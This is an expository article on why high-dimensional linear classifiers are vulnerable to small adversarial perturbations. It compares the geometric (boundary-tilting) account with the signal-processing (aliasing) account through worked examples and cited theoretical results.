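# Why high-dimensional linear classifiers are vulnerable to small perturbations: the signal-processing and geometric accounts

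## What are linear classifiers, overparameterisation and adversarial perturbations?

A linear classifier sorts objects into two classes. It multiplies each measured property of an object by a fixed weight, adds up the products and picks the class from the sign of the total. Programs that sort documents often work this way, using the count of each word as a measured property. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an object, chosen to alter the classifier's answer. Interest in such changes comes mostly from neural networks, where a change too faint for people to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Linear classifiers can have the same weakness, and for them one can calculate the smallest damaging change by hand.

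### Scores and boundaries

A linear classifier takes a list of d measured properties, or features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and has a list of d weights, w = (w₁, …, w_d). The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A positive score gives the label +1 and a negative score gives −1. The points whose score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

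Take w = (3, 4). The point (2, 1) has the score 6 + 4 = 10, so its label is +1; the point (1, −2) has the score 3 − 8 = −5, so its label is −1. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. Doubling w would double every score and leave that line exactly where it is, which means that a score of 10 tells us nothing about safety until we compare it with the size of w. (Many classifiers also add a constant b, the intercept, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. The distance formula below then holds with w·x + b in place of w·x.)

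### The distance to the boundary

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and a norm, ‖δ‖, measures how big it is. Two norms matter most. The ℓ2 norm is total length in the everyday sense, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so if every pixel of an image shifts by 0.01, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.01 however many pixels there are. Each norm has a dual norm, which is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

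‖w‖∗ = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The smallest perturbation that carries x to the boundary then has size

|w·x| / ‖w‖∗.

To reach the boundary, δ must cancel the score, so w·δ = −w·x. By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ changes the score by at most ‖w‖∗‖δ‖. Hence |w·x| ≤ ‖w‖∗‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least |w·x| / ‖w‖∗. To show that this size is enough, let u be a perturbation of size 1 that attains the maximum, so that w·u = ‖w‖∗. Moving x by |w·x| / ‖w‖∗, along −u if the score is positive and along +u if it is negative, brings the score to zero and puts the point on the boundary. Any further step in the same direction flips the label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds its adversarial examples this way, adding an arbitrarily small amount to |w·x + b| to push the point across.

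For the ℓ2 norm, the best direction is w itself, scaled to length 1, and the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move every coordinate by the full amount, and should choose each direction according to the sign of that coordinate's weight. For a perturbation of size 1, the score then changes by |w₁| + … + |w_d|, the ℓ1 norm of w. More generally, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the nearest boundary point in closed form for this family of norms and credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997). The results for w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1) are as follows.

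| How the attacker's change is measured | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (total length) | 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ (largest change to any coordinate) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (0.57, −0.43) |
| ℓ1 (sum of the changes) | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (2, −1.5) |

The ℓ∞ attack changes both coordinates by the same amount, while the ℓ1 attack changes only the coordinate with the larger weight. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) found the same pattern in VGG-19, an image-recognition network. The smallest perturbation was spread over all the pixels for large p and concentrated on a few for p near 1.

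A point's margin is its distance to the boundary, measured in a chosen norm. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) states that an attacker who can change x by at most ε in that norm succeeds exactly when ε‖w‖∗ ≥ |w·x|. So a classifier is easy to fool at x when the score |w·x| is small relative to the size of the weights, ‖w‖∗. It is harder to explain why training would produce such weights.

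### More weights than examples

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier is overparameterised when its number of weights, d, is greater than n. It interpolates when it fits every label exactly, so that w·xᵢ = yᵢ for all i. These conditions form n equations in d unknowns. When d > n, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy them, unless some training input is a linear combination of the others.

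The smallest overparameterised case has two weights and one training example, (2, 1) with label +1. Interpolation requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The vectors (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −19) all satisfy this, but their scores at the new point (1, 1) are 0.5, 1 and −9, so the third predicts a different label from the other two. They also differ in how large a perturbation is needed to misclassify the training point. Its score is 1 in each case, so its ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1/‖w‖, which is smaller for longer weight vectors. The distance is 2 for the first vector, 1 for the second and less than 0.05 for the third.

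The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector that fits all the labels. Here it is (0.4, 0.2), with length 0.45, and its boundary is 2.24 from the training point. No line through the origin could be farther from the point, since the point is only 2.24 from the origin.

The maximum-margin classifier is the separating hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training point is largest. It is given by the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits a theorem from robust optimisation that makes the link between margin and attacks exact. For separable data, the classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of the training points is also the one with the largest margin and the one with the smallest dual norm under those constraints.

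The two definitions differ only in requiring "exactly 1" or "at least 1", but this can change the classifier. Take two training points, (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label +1. The only interpolator is w = (1, −2), and it leaves both points 0.45 from the boundary. The maximum-margin classifier is w = (1, 0), which leaves them at distances 1 and 3. Interpolation tilts the boundary because it has to reduce the second point's score from 3 to 1, even though that point is already well inside its class.

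Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, 2021) proved that, for Gaussian features and sufficient overparameterisation, every training point very probably becomes a support vector, meaning that its constraint holds with equality. The maximum-margin classifier then interpolates the labels, so it is the same as the minimum-norm interpolator. The researchers had first noticed this with sine and cosine features. In an example with 32 training points, 16,384 features and 10% of the labels wrong, the two solutions agreed as long as the fit did not favour low frequencies too strongly.

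### What training finds without a penalty

Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimises. Even without one, ordinary training drifts towards these two solutions.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the square loss, the sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², that direction is always a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on its current error. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a combination of training inputs. Every other interpolator equals the shortest one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, which adds length and changes no training score. Gradient descent never adds such a vector, so it ends at the shortest, or minimum-norm, interpolator. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives this proof in three lines.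 In the one-example case above, w moves only along the direction (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2).

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) for each example, is the more common choice for classification, but it has no minimum on separable data. Increasing the scores y w·x always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. Once the scores are large, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−score), so the examples with the smallest scores dominate. The direction of w therefore approaches that of a combination of the points nearest the boundary, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

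It gets there very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but the error in the direction only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss roughly a thousandfold and the error in direction by about half. A classifier that someone has trained for a reasonable time may still be some way from its limit. (There is also a wrinkle with the intercept: if b enters as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, the limit keeps b small too, and is no longer quite the standard maximum-margin classifier.)

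The results above are for gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients, plus a small "stability constant" that prevents division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that when this constant is small but positive, Adam first nearly maximises a margin that measures w by its largest coordinate, and only much later approaches the maximum Euclidean (ℓ2) margin. According to *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), the learning-rate schedule determines whether Adam maximises any fixed margin in deep linear networks.

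Together, the theorems of Faghri and colleagues and Soudry and colleagues imply that plain gradient descent, run for long enough, finds the linear classifier that best withstands ℓ2 attacks. That classifier can still be fragile, because the guarantee covers only the training points, and new points may lie much closer to the boundary. The guarantee also covers only perturbations of the numbers that the classifier multiplies by its weights, which may not be the numbers an attacker can change.

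### Attacking inputs and attacking features

A feature map φ is a fixed function that turns an input x into a longer list of numbers. The linear classifier is applied to this list, so the score becomes w·φ(x). The score is still linear in the weights, so everything above about training applies, but it may be highly nonlinear in x.

An attacker who can change the features directly can move φ(x) in any direction, and the distance formula gives the smallest move that flips the label. An attacker who can change only the input from x to x + δ can reach only the feature vectors φ(x + δ). For example, suppose the input is a single number t, with φ(t) = (1, cos 100t). At t = 0, where φ = (1, 1), the weight vectors (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) both give a score of 1.5. They also have the same length, so both have an ℓ2 margin of 1.34 against attacks on the features. When the attacker changes the input instead,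 the first score, 0.5 + cos 100t, reaches zero at t = 0.021, but the second, 1 + 0.5 cos 100t, never drops below 0.5, so no change to the input can flip its label.

A margin in feature space can make an input seem much safer or much less safe than it is. Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, also object to studying attacks on the features alone. When features outnumber training examples, such an attacker can perturb the features in more independent directions than there are examples, which they consider unrealistically powerful. They instead let the attacker change only the input, which is one-dimensional. The simple formula then no longer applies, so one has to track how the score changes as the input moves.

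### Low test error, high robust error

Test error is the share of new points, drawn from the same source as the training data, that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong after the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget ε. Points that were already wrong count too, so robust error is never below test error. If the attack changes the numbers that the weights multiply, the rest of the robust error comes from correctly classified points within ε of the boundary. For example, if a classifier labels 990 of 1,000 test points correctly, and 900 of those lie within 0.1 of the boundary, its test error is 1% and its robust error at ε = 0.1 is 91%.

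(A large enough perturbation may change what the object really is, and then the new label is no mistake. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore single out consistent attacks, which leave the true score as it was.)

The definitions allow a gap that wide, and more data need not close it. Narang and colleagues prove this in a model with no wrong labels, where the true rule is among those the classifier could have learned. In a range of settings, test error tends to 0 as the training set grows, while robust error tends to 1. The perturbations needed also shrink, in proportion to 1/n. The classifier therefore labels nearly every new point correctly, but almost all of these points lie very close to one it mislabels.

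Two accounts try to explain this vulnerability. In the geometric account, it comes from the position of the boundary. A learned hyperplane can tilt away from the direction that truly separates the classes, into directions along which the data hardly vary, and so pass close to almost every point. The tilt causes few errors on ordinary data because they vary so little in those directions, but an attacker can move points along them.

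In the signal-processing account, when there are too few samples, the true feature has aliases, which are other features that take the same values at every training point. The minimum-norm interpolator spreads the signal across the true feature and its aliases. The true feature keeps enough weight to give most new points the right sign, but the aliases can change the score's sign at a nearby point.

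## Does high dimension alone make a linear classifier easy to fool?

An older explanation is that an input with many coordinates gives an attacker many places to make changes, and changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score. This requires neither a tilted boundary nor aliases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), when adversarial examples were usually blamed on the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. They argued that a plain linear model has the same weakness.

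### Many small changes

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" bases its argument on the limited precision of measurements. A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore give the same label to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel, but a linear classifier may not. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the best attack follows the sign of each weight and moves the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector w. If w has d coordinates with average magnitude m, the change is εmd. With m fixed, this change grows in proportion to d, while ε does not depend on d.

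Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then a sum of d independent terms, which mostly cancel. The variance of the sum is d, so its typical size is √d. An attacker can choose the sign of each coordinate's change so that they all push the score in the same direction. A step of size e in each coordinate then moves the score by e·d, so flipping a typical point takes e = √d/d = 1/√d.

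At d = 100, the typical score is 10 and the attacker needs e = 0.1. At d = 10,000, the typical score is 100 and e = 0.01 is enough, a hundredth of the ordinary variation in each coordinate. (The score divided by √d is close to a standard normal variable when d is large, so at d = 10,000 a step of 0.01 flips about 68% of points, and a step of 0.02 about 95%.)

The example shows fragility only if the attack is consistent, meaning that the true class depends on something the attack does not change.

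Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the attack on real images. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted with the logistic loss, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels. The classifier got 1.6% of the digits wrong before the attack and 99% wrong after it changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is clearly visible, but they argue that people can still read the altered digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink.

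(They went on to argue that neural networks are fragile because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that step: the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many different linear pieces of the network.)

### The score can grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this argument leaves out the growth of the score itself. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as d increases, the score and the change in the score grow in proportion. Their ratio stays constant, so the extra coordinates don't help the attacker.

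They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51, and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine, which looks for a large margin, had a 2.7% error rate at either size. The perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits had an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

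The distance formula predicts this result. Enlarging an image roughly repeats each coordinate k times. If the weights are repeated too, the score grows by a factor of k. The ℓ1 norm of w also grows by k, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary does not change. The ℓ2 norm of w grows only by √k, so the ℓ2 distance grows by √k, the same factor as the length of the image. Here √k is 200/28, or about 7.1, which predicts a perturbation of 33, compared with the measured 31.

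In the example with weights of ±1, by contrast, the score grew only like √d, because the coordinates were independent and their contributions cancelled. A small extension covers both cases. Suppose that class membership shifts every coordinate by an amount μ, upwards for one class and downwards for the other, and that each weight has the sign matching its shift. Independent noise of variance 1 is added to each coordinate. With y = ±1 for the true class,

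y(w·x) = μd + g√d,

where g is approximately a standard normal variable. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm of w, which is d, gives the step that the attacker needs at a correctly classified point:

e = μ + g/√d.

Adding coordinates shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. If μ stays at 0.2 as d grows, the attacker still needs a step of about 0.2, so the objection holds. The objection fails if μ shrinks as d grows. For example, with μ = 2/√d, the classes overlap equally at every d, but the necessary step shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

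A linear classifier can also be easy to fool because of its weights. Suppose one coordinate equals +1 or −1 according to the class, with no noise, and d further coordinates are pure noise of variance 1. A classifier with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation that changes each coordinate by less than 1. Changing the weight on each noise coordinate to 0.5/√d adds noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the score, which lowers accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, but it also adds 0.5√d to the ℓ1 norm of w.

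| Where the class signal lies | Error at d = 100 and at d = 10,000 | Typical step needed, d = 100 | Typical step needed, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every coordinate, μ = 0.2 | 2.3%; practically 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In every coordinate, μ = 2/√d | 2.3%; 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| In one coordinate, with stray weights on d others | 2.3%; 2.3% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The last two rows have nearly the same numbers for different reasons. The vulnerability in the second row comes from the data, and choosing other weights would not help much. In the third, it comes entirely from the weights, and the ℓ∞ norm makes it look especially severe. Measured in ℓ2, the stray weights reduce the distance to the boundary only from 1 to 0.89, because their combined ℓ2 length is 0.5.

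Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class put weights near zero on the left half and near 1 on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, which means changing each of that half's 5,000 pixels by 0.5. A person would also place the resulting image midway between the classes. The earlier ±1 example also had 10,000 coordinates but needed a step of only 0.01.

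They are less persuasive when they say that the attacks on MNIST are hardly adversarial. The perturbations are visible and look much like the average 3 minus the average 7, as one would expect from a classifier that compares an image with the two averages, but this is only one data set. Goodfellow and colleagues also originally claimed less than the objection suggests, writing that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. The calculation above supports both that claim and the objection that high dimension alone is not enough.

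*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bounds the robustness of a linear classifier using a property of the data rather than the dimension. If two classes are equally common and a linear classifier without an intercept makes no errors, the average ℓ2 distance from the data to its decision boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. This is because an input x with label y = ±1 lies at distance y(w·x)/‖w‖ from the boundary. The average of this quantity over the data is the dot product of the unit vector w/‖w‖ with half the difference between the class means, which cannot exceed the length of that half-difference. Errors loosen the bound by 2M times the error rate, where M is the greatest length of any input. When the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is therefore vulnerable to small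 perturbations, in any number of dimensions.

### Worst-case changes and random noise

Whatever the data, high dimension makes every linear classifier more vulnerable to an attacker's perturbation than to random noise of the same size.

In the ±1 example at d = 10,000, an attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.01, choosing each sign to push the score the same way, moves the score by 100. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. More generally, a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, and a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/√d along w. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the best attack to reach the boundary.

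Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to noise as the greatest perturbation length at which no more than a small share of random directions change the label. For a share of 1%, they prove that a linear classifier's robustness to noise is at least 0.31√d times the length of its smallest adversarial perturbation, on average over the data. An upper bound on this ratio also grows like √d, so the ratio itself grows at that rate.

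Their illustration uses square images with a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. No linear classifier can use the direction of the line, but summing all the pixels detects the brightness difference and separates the classes perfectly. With d = 2,500 pixels and a = 0.002, changing every pixel by a moves the image to the boundary. This perturbation has ℓ2 length 0.1, while the image has length about 7. Random noise has to be at least 15 times longer than this perturbation (about 21 times by a normal approximation). Since half the distance between the class means is also 0.1, no other error-free linear classifier is more robust on average.

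The attack is consistent if the line's direction defines the true class, since the line has not turned. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, the same researchers give a quadratic classifier that does depend on the line's direction. Fooling it takes a perturbation of length 0.71, however small a is. So even with the same data and dimension, the type of classifier greatly affects how large a perturbation is needed to fool it.

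The gap also appears on real digits. A linear support vector machine trained to separate 4s from 5s in MNIST, with each image scaled to length 1, misclassified 7% of the test images. The average smallest attack had length 0.08, and the average tolerable noise had length 0.97, about 12 times as much. With 784 pixels, √d is 28, and the normal approximation for a 1% share gives a ratio of 28/2.33, also about 12. A classifier that tolerates noise well may therefore still have a boundary very close to its inputs.

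Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, consider an attacker with partial control over the direction, who can combine m random directions freely but use no others. Only the part of w in the m-dimensional subspace they span helps the attacker, and its squared length is about m/d of the squared length of w. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's.

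Because of the square root, controlling even a small fraction of the directions helps an attacker considerably. With 10,000 coordinates, an attacker limited to one random direction needs a perturbation about 100 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. With 100 random directions, 1% of the total, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times as long, and with 2,500 it needs to be twice as long. These estimates are accurate for subspaces of a few hundred dimensions or more, but rough for a single direction, which may happen to lie almost exactly along the boundary. In four trained image networks, the measured perturbations averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length for subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension.

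None of this shows that the attack is small. If the boundary is far away, an attack must be large to reach it, and random noise must be much larger.

### When almost every point is near a boundary

Other work does aim to show that small perturbations must be enough to fool a classifier, whether linear or nonlinear. It rests on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. On a sphere in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n times the radius in size, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, wherever the poles are placed. A region that covers half the sphere is therefore close to nearly every other point. An isoperimetric inequality makes this precise by identifying which region of a given size has the fewest points nearby. On the sphere, that region is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off.

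Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes of points that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in n dimensions. They proved that if a model labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, however the errors are arranged. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so the formula gives about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000.

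A network trained in 500 dimensions made no mistake on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The theorem applies to models that make errors, but it doesn't imply that a model must make any. Another network, with a quadratic form that suits the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly after 50 million examples, so it had no adversarial examples.

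Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that each image comes from a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth: changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class takes up more than half of the distribution, more than 80% of images have a perturbation shorter than 2L that changes their label, whatever the classifier. When images are scaled to match the lists, their typical length is about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, the perturbations are shorter than 2, while a typical image has a length of about 100.

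If the coordinates in the ±1 example are normal, the example is a special case with L = 1, because the generator leaves the list unchanged. A flat boundary that splits the data in half then has no more points within a given ℓ2 distance of it than a curved boundary that does the same. The vulnerability in this setting comes from the data rather than from linearity, because the data are spread so evenly in all directions that any rule that cuts them in half must pass close to most of them.

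Everything then depends on whether real data are spread out like this. The theorems of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, put a number on it. For images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, let U be the greatest density of a class, compared with a uniform spread over all possible images. If the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to that class, the probability that a random member is already misclassified, or becomes so within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

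1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a uniformly spread class, U is 1, and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.97%. Once U exceeds about 3,400, the bound at ε = 1 falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Even a class whose images use only half the range of 12 pixels, and are uniform otherwise, exceeds that threshold, with U = 2¹² = 4,096. The same formula applies to ℓ∞ attacks, which the original argument considered, but the guarantee is even weaker because a step of ε = 1 covers the whole range of every pixel.

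Dimension alone does not change these limits. Shafahi and colleagues show this with "big MNIST", in which each pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the length of the image vector. This extends the calculation for enlarged digits from linear classifiers to all classifiers. Networks they trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool as the images grew, but they attribute this to the weakness of the training. They also compared MNIST at 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (3,072 dimensions). The photographs, which vary in many more ways, were far easier to attack.

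Measured attacks on image networks also use much smaller perturbations than these theorems require. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that perturbations of 10% of the image's length can change the labels of at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, whatever the classifier. Perturbations of 0.023% were enough to do this in an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough in one trained to resist attacks, which is still 50 times below the limit. Most of the fragility must therefore come from the classifiers, unless the estimated limit is much too loose, which the researchers think possible. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) adds that people seem to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that the data allow both.

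Researchers who prove such bounds tend to be cautious about them. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the bounds are proven for specific distributions, not for those that produce images or voices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

### What is left to explain

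High dimension explains why random noise rarely causes the errors that an attacker can cause. It also explains why a perturbation can be so faint, since a change of ℓ2 length r, spread evenly over d coordinates, alters each by only r/√d. But dimension doesn't determine r, which depends on how the boundary lies relative to the data.

Gilmer and colleagues divided the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, placed so that 1% of the images lay beyond it. The average distance from an image to the region beyond the boundary was 6.59. They then placed a second flat boundary in the same space, perpendicular to a direction in which the digits hardly vary. Only 0.01% of the images lay beyond this one, but the average distance to that region was just 0.084.

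## How does the geometric account explain small distances to the boundary?

Gilmer and colleagues placed their second boundary by hand. Tanay and Griffin argue that training can produce such boundaries by tilting them into directions along which the data hardly vary, an effect they call boundary tilting.

### A tilt that costs almost no accuracy

Suppose every object has two features. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second is unrelated to the class and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights (1, 0) classify every object correctly and leave each one at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights (1, 10) add ten times the second feature to the score, which typically moves it by 0.1. This is far too little to change the sign of a score near 1 or −1, so this classifier also makes practically no mistakes. But its weight vector has length 10.05, so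 the typical distance to the boundary is only 0.1.

An attack moves the object (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.1). This barely changes the first feature, the only one that matters, but shifts the second by ten times its usual variation. Ordinary objects never have such values, so a test on ordinary objects would not reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin picture real data as occupying a thin surface (a "submanifold") within the space of all possible inputs. A boundary can separate the classes cleanly on this surface and still run close to it elsewhere.

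They also calculate how much a tilt changes the labels when the data are normally distributed around a point on the boundary. Let v be the variance of the data along the original weight vector, and v_z the variance along the direction of the tilt. Turning the weight vector through an angle θ then changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ)

of the points. If the two variances are equal, the cloud of points is round and the share is θ/π, the part of the circle that the boundary sweeps over. Squashing the cloud along the tilt direction multiplies tan θ by √(v_z/v), so the boundary sweeps over far fewer points. With a variance along the tilt direction a million times smaller than v, the formula gives the following.

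| Tilt θ | Labels that change | Distance to the boundary, compared with no tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.03% | 71% |
| 81° | 0.2% | 16% |
| 89° | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.17% |

The distances are for a point with no component along the tilt direction. A tilt of 89° brings the boundary 57 times closer to such a point but adds at most 1.8 percentage points of error, because the error rate can rise by no more than the share of labels that change. If the data do not vary in the tilt direction, no tilt short of 90° changes any label.

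### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin measure a boundary's tilt against the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. That classifier's weight vector points along the line between the two class means. The deviation angle, θ, is the angle between that line and the learned weight vector.

This angle determines the average distance to the boundary. With misclassified points counted as negative, the average for two equally common classes is the dot product of w/‖w‖ with half the difference between the class means, m₊ − m₋, as in Fawzi and colleagues' bound. An intercept makes no difference, because it cancels. Hence, as Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed,

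average distance = ½ ‖m₊ − m₋‖ cos θ.

The nearest-centroid direction therefore attains the maximum that the bound allows, and the cosine gives the loss from any tilt.

Tanay and Griffin's measure of "adversarial strength" starts from a reflection. Reflecting an input in the boundary reverses its score, so the classifier is as confident in the new label as it was in the old one. If the reflected input still looks like the original, it is a strong adversarial example. If it looks like a typical member of the other class, the classifier has made no mistake. They therefore reflect the mean of one class and define the strength as

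arctan(distance from the reflected mean to the other class's mean / distance that the reflection moved it).

In the two-feature example with weights (1, 10), reflecting the mean (1, 0) across the boundary gives about (0.98, −0.20). This point is 0.2 from the original mean and 1.99 from the other mean, (−1, 0). The ratio of the second distance to the first is 10, so the strength is 84°. The deviation angle is also 84°, because the two angles are equal when the boundary passes midway between the means. A boundary closer to one mean produces stronger adversarial examples for that class. With weights (1, 0), the reflection lands exactly on the other mean and the strength is zero.

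Tilting the boundary can also reduce errors. Suppose the first pixel of a photograph has brightness y + L, where y = ±1 is the class and L is the lighting, and the second pixel has brightness L. If L is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the nearest-centroid classifier uses only the first pixel and misclassifies 16% of photographs. A classifier with weights (1, −1) subtracts the lighting and makes no errors. Its deviation angle is 45°, and the average distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.71.

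Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy allows for such cases. Type 0 adversarial examples fool the nearest-centroid classifier. Type 1 examples fool classifiers that tilt no further than is needed for the lowest possible error rate (45° for the photographs). Type 2 examples fool classifiers that tilt further than that, so a classifier with a smaller deviation angle would be at least as accurate. One can object that the taxonomy counts the nearest-centroid classifier as the least vulnerable by definition, even when it misclassifies 16% of its inputs.

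### How fitting noisy points tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute tilts of type 2 to overfitting. A few unusual training points are enough to cause one. For example, a training set might have many points at (1, 0) with label +1 and many at (−1, 0) with label −1, plus one odd point at (−0.5, 0.1) with label +1 and another at (0.5, −0.1) with label −1. The weights (1, 0) misclassify both odd points. To fit them, a classifier has to rely on the second feature, and it needs a large weight there because the odd points differ from the rest by only 0.1 in that feature. The maximum-margin classifier has the weights (1, 15), which are turned by 86° from (1, 0). Every training point now lies 0.07 from the boundary, which is 15 times closer than before for all but the two odd points.

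A soft-margin support vector machine (SVM) can leave such points misclassified, whereas a hard-margin SVM allows no training errors. The soft-margin SVM minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the penalties max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) over the training points. A small C amounts to strong regularisation because it reduces the penalty for errors relative to the penalty for large weights.

The 2018 paper explains how this affects the angle. The score is ‖w‖ times the signed distance to the boundary. If the weights are so short that every point has y(w·x + b) < 1, every point incurs a penalty, and the total is a constant minus ‖w‖ times the sum of the distances. Minimising this total maximises the average distance, which favours the nearest-centroid direction. If the weights are long, nearly all of the penalty comes from misclassified points, so training reduces their errors even when this brings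 the boundary close to the other points. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proved that, for classes of equal size, the weights point exactly along the line between the means once C is below a threshold that depends on the diameter of the training set.

### Measured tilts

Tanay and Griffin first tested this on their images with a random left half and a black or white right half, for which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. They replaced 5% of the images with completely random ones, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5%. A soft-margin machine got 2.2% of the training images wrong, so it overfitted slightly, and its deviation angle was 3°. A hard-margin machine fitted every training image, and its angle was 87°. By the cosine formula, the larger angle makes the average distance to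 the boundary about 21 times shorter. The perturbations that fooled this machine were barely visible and looked like random noise.

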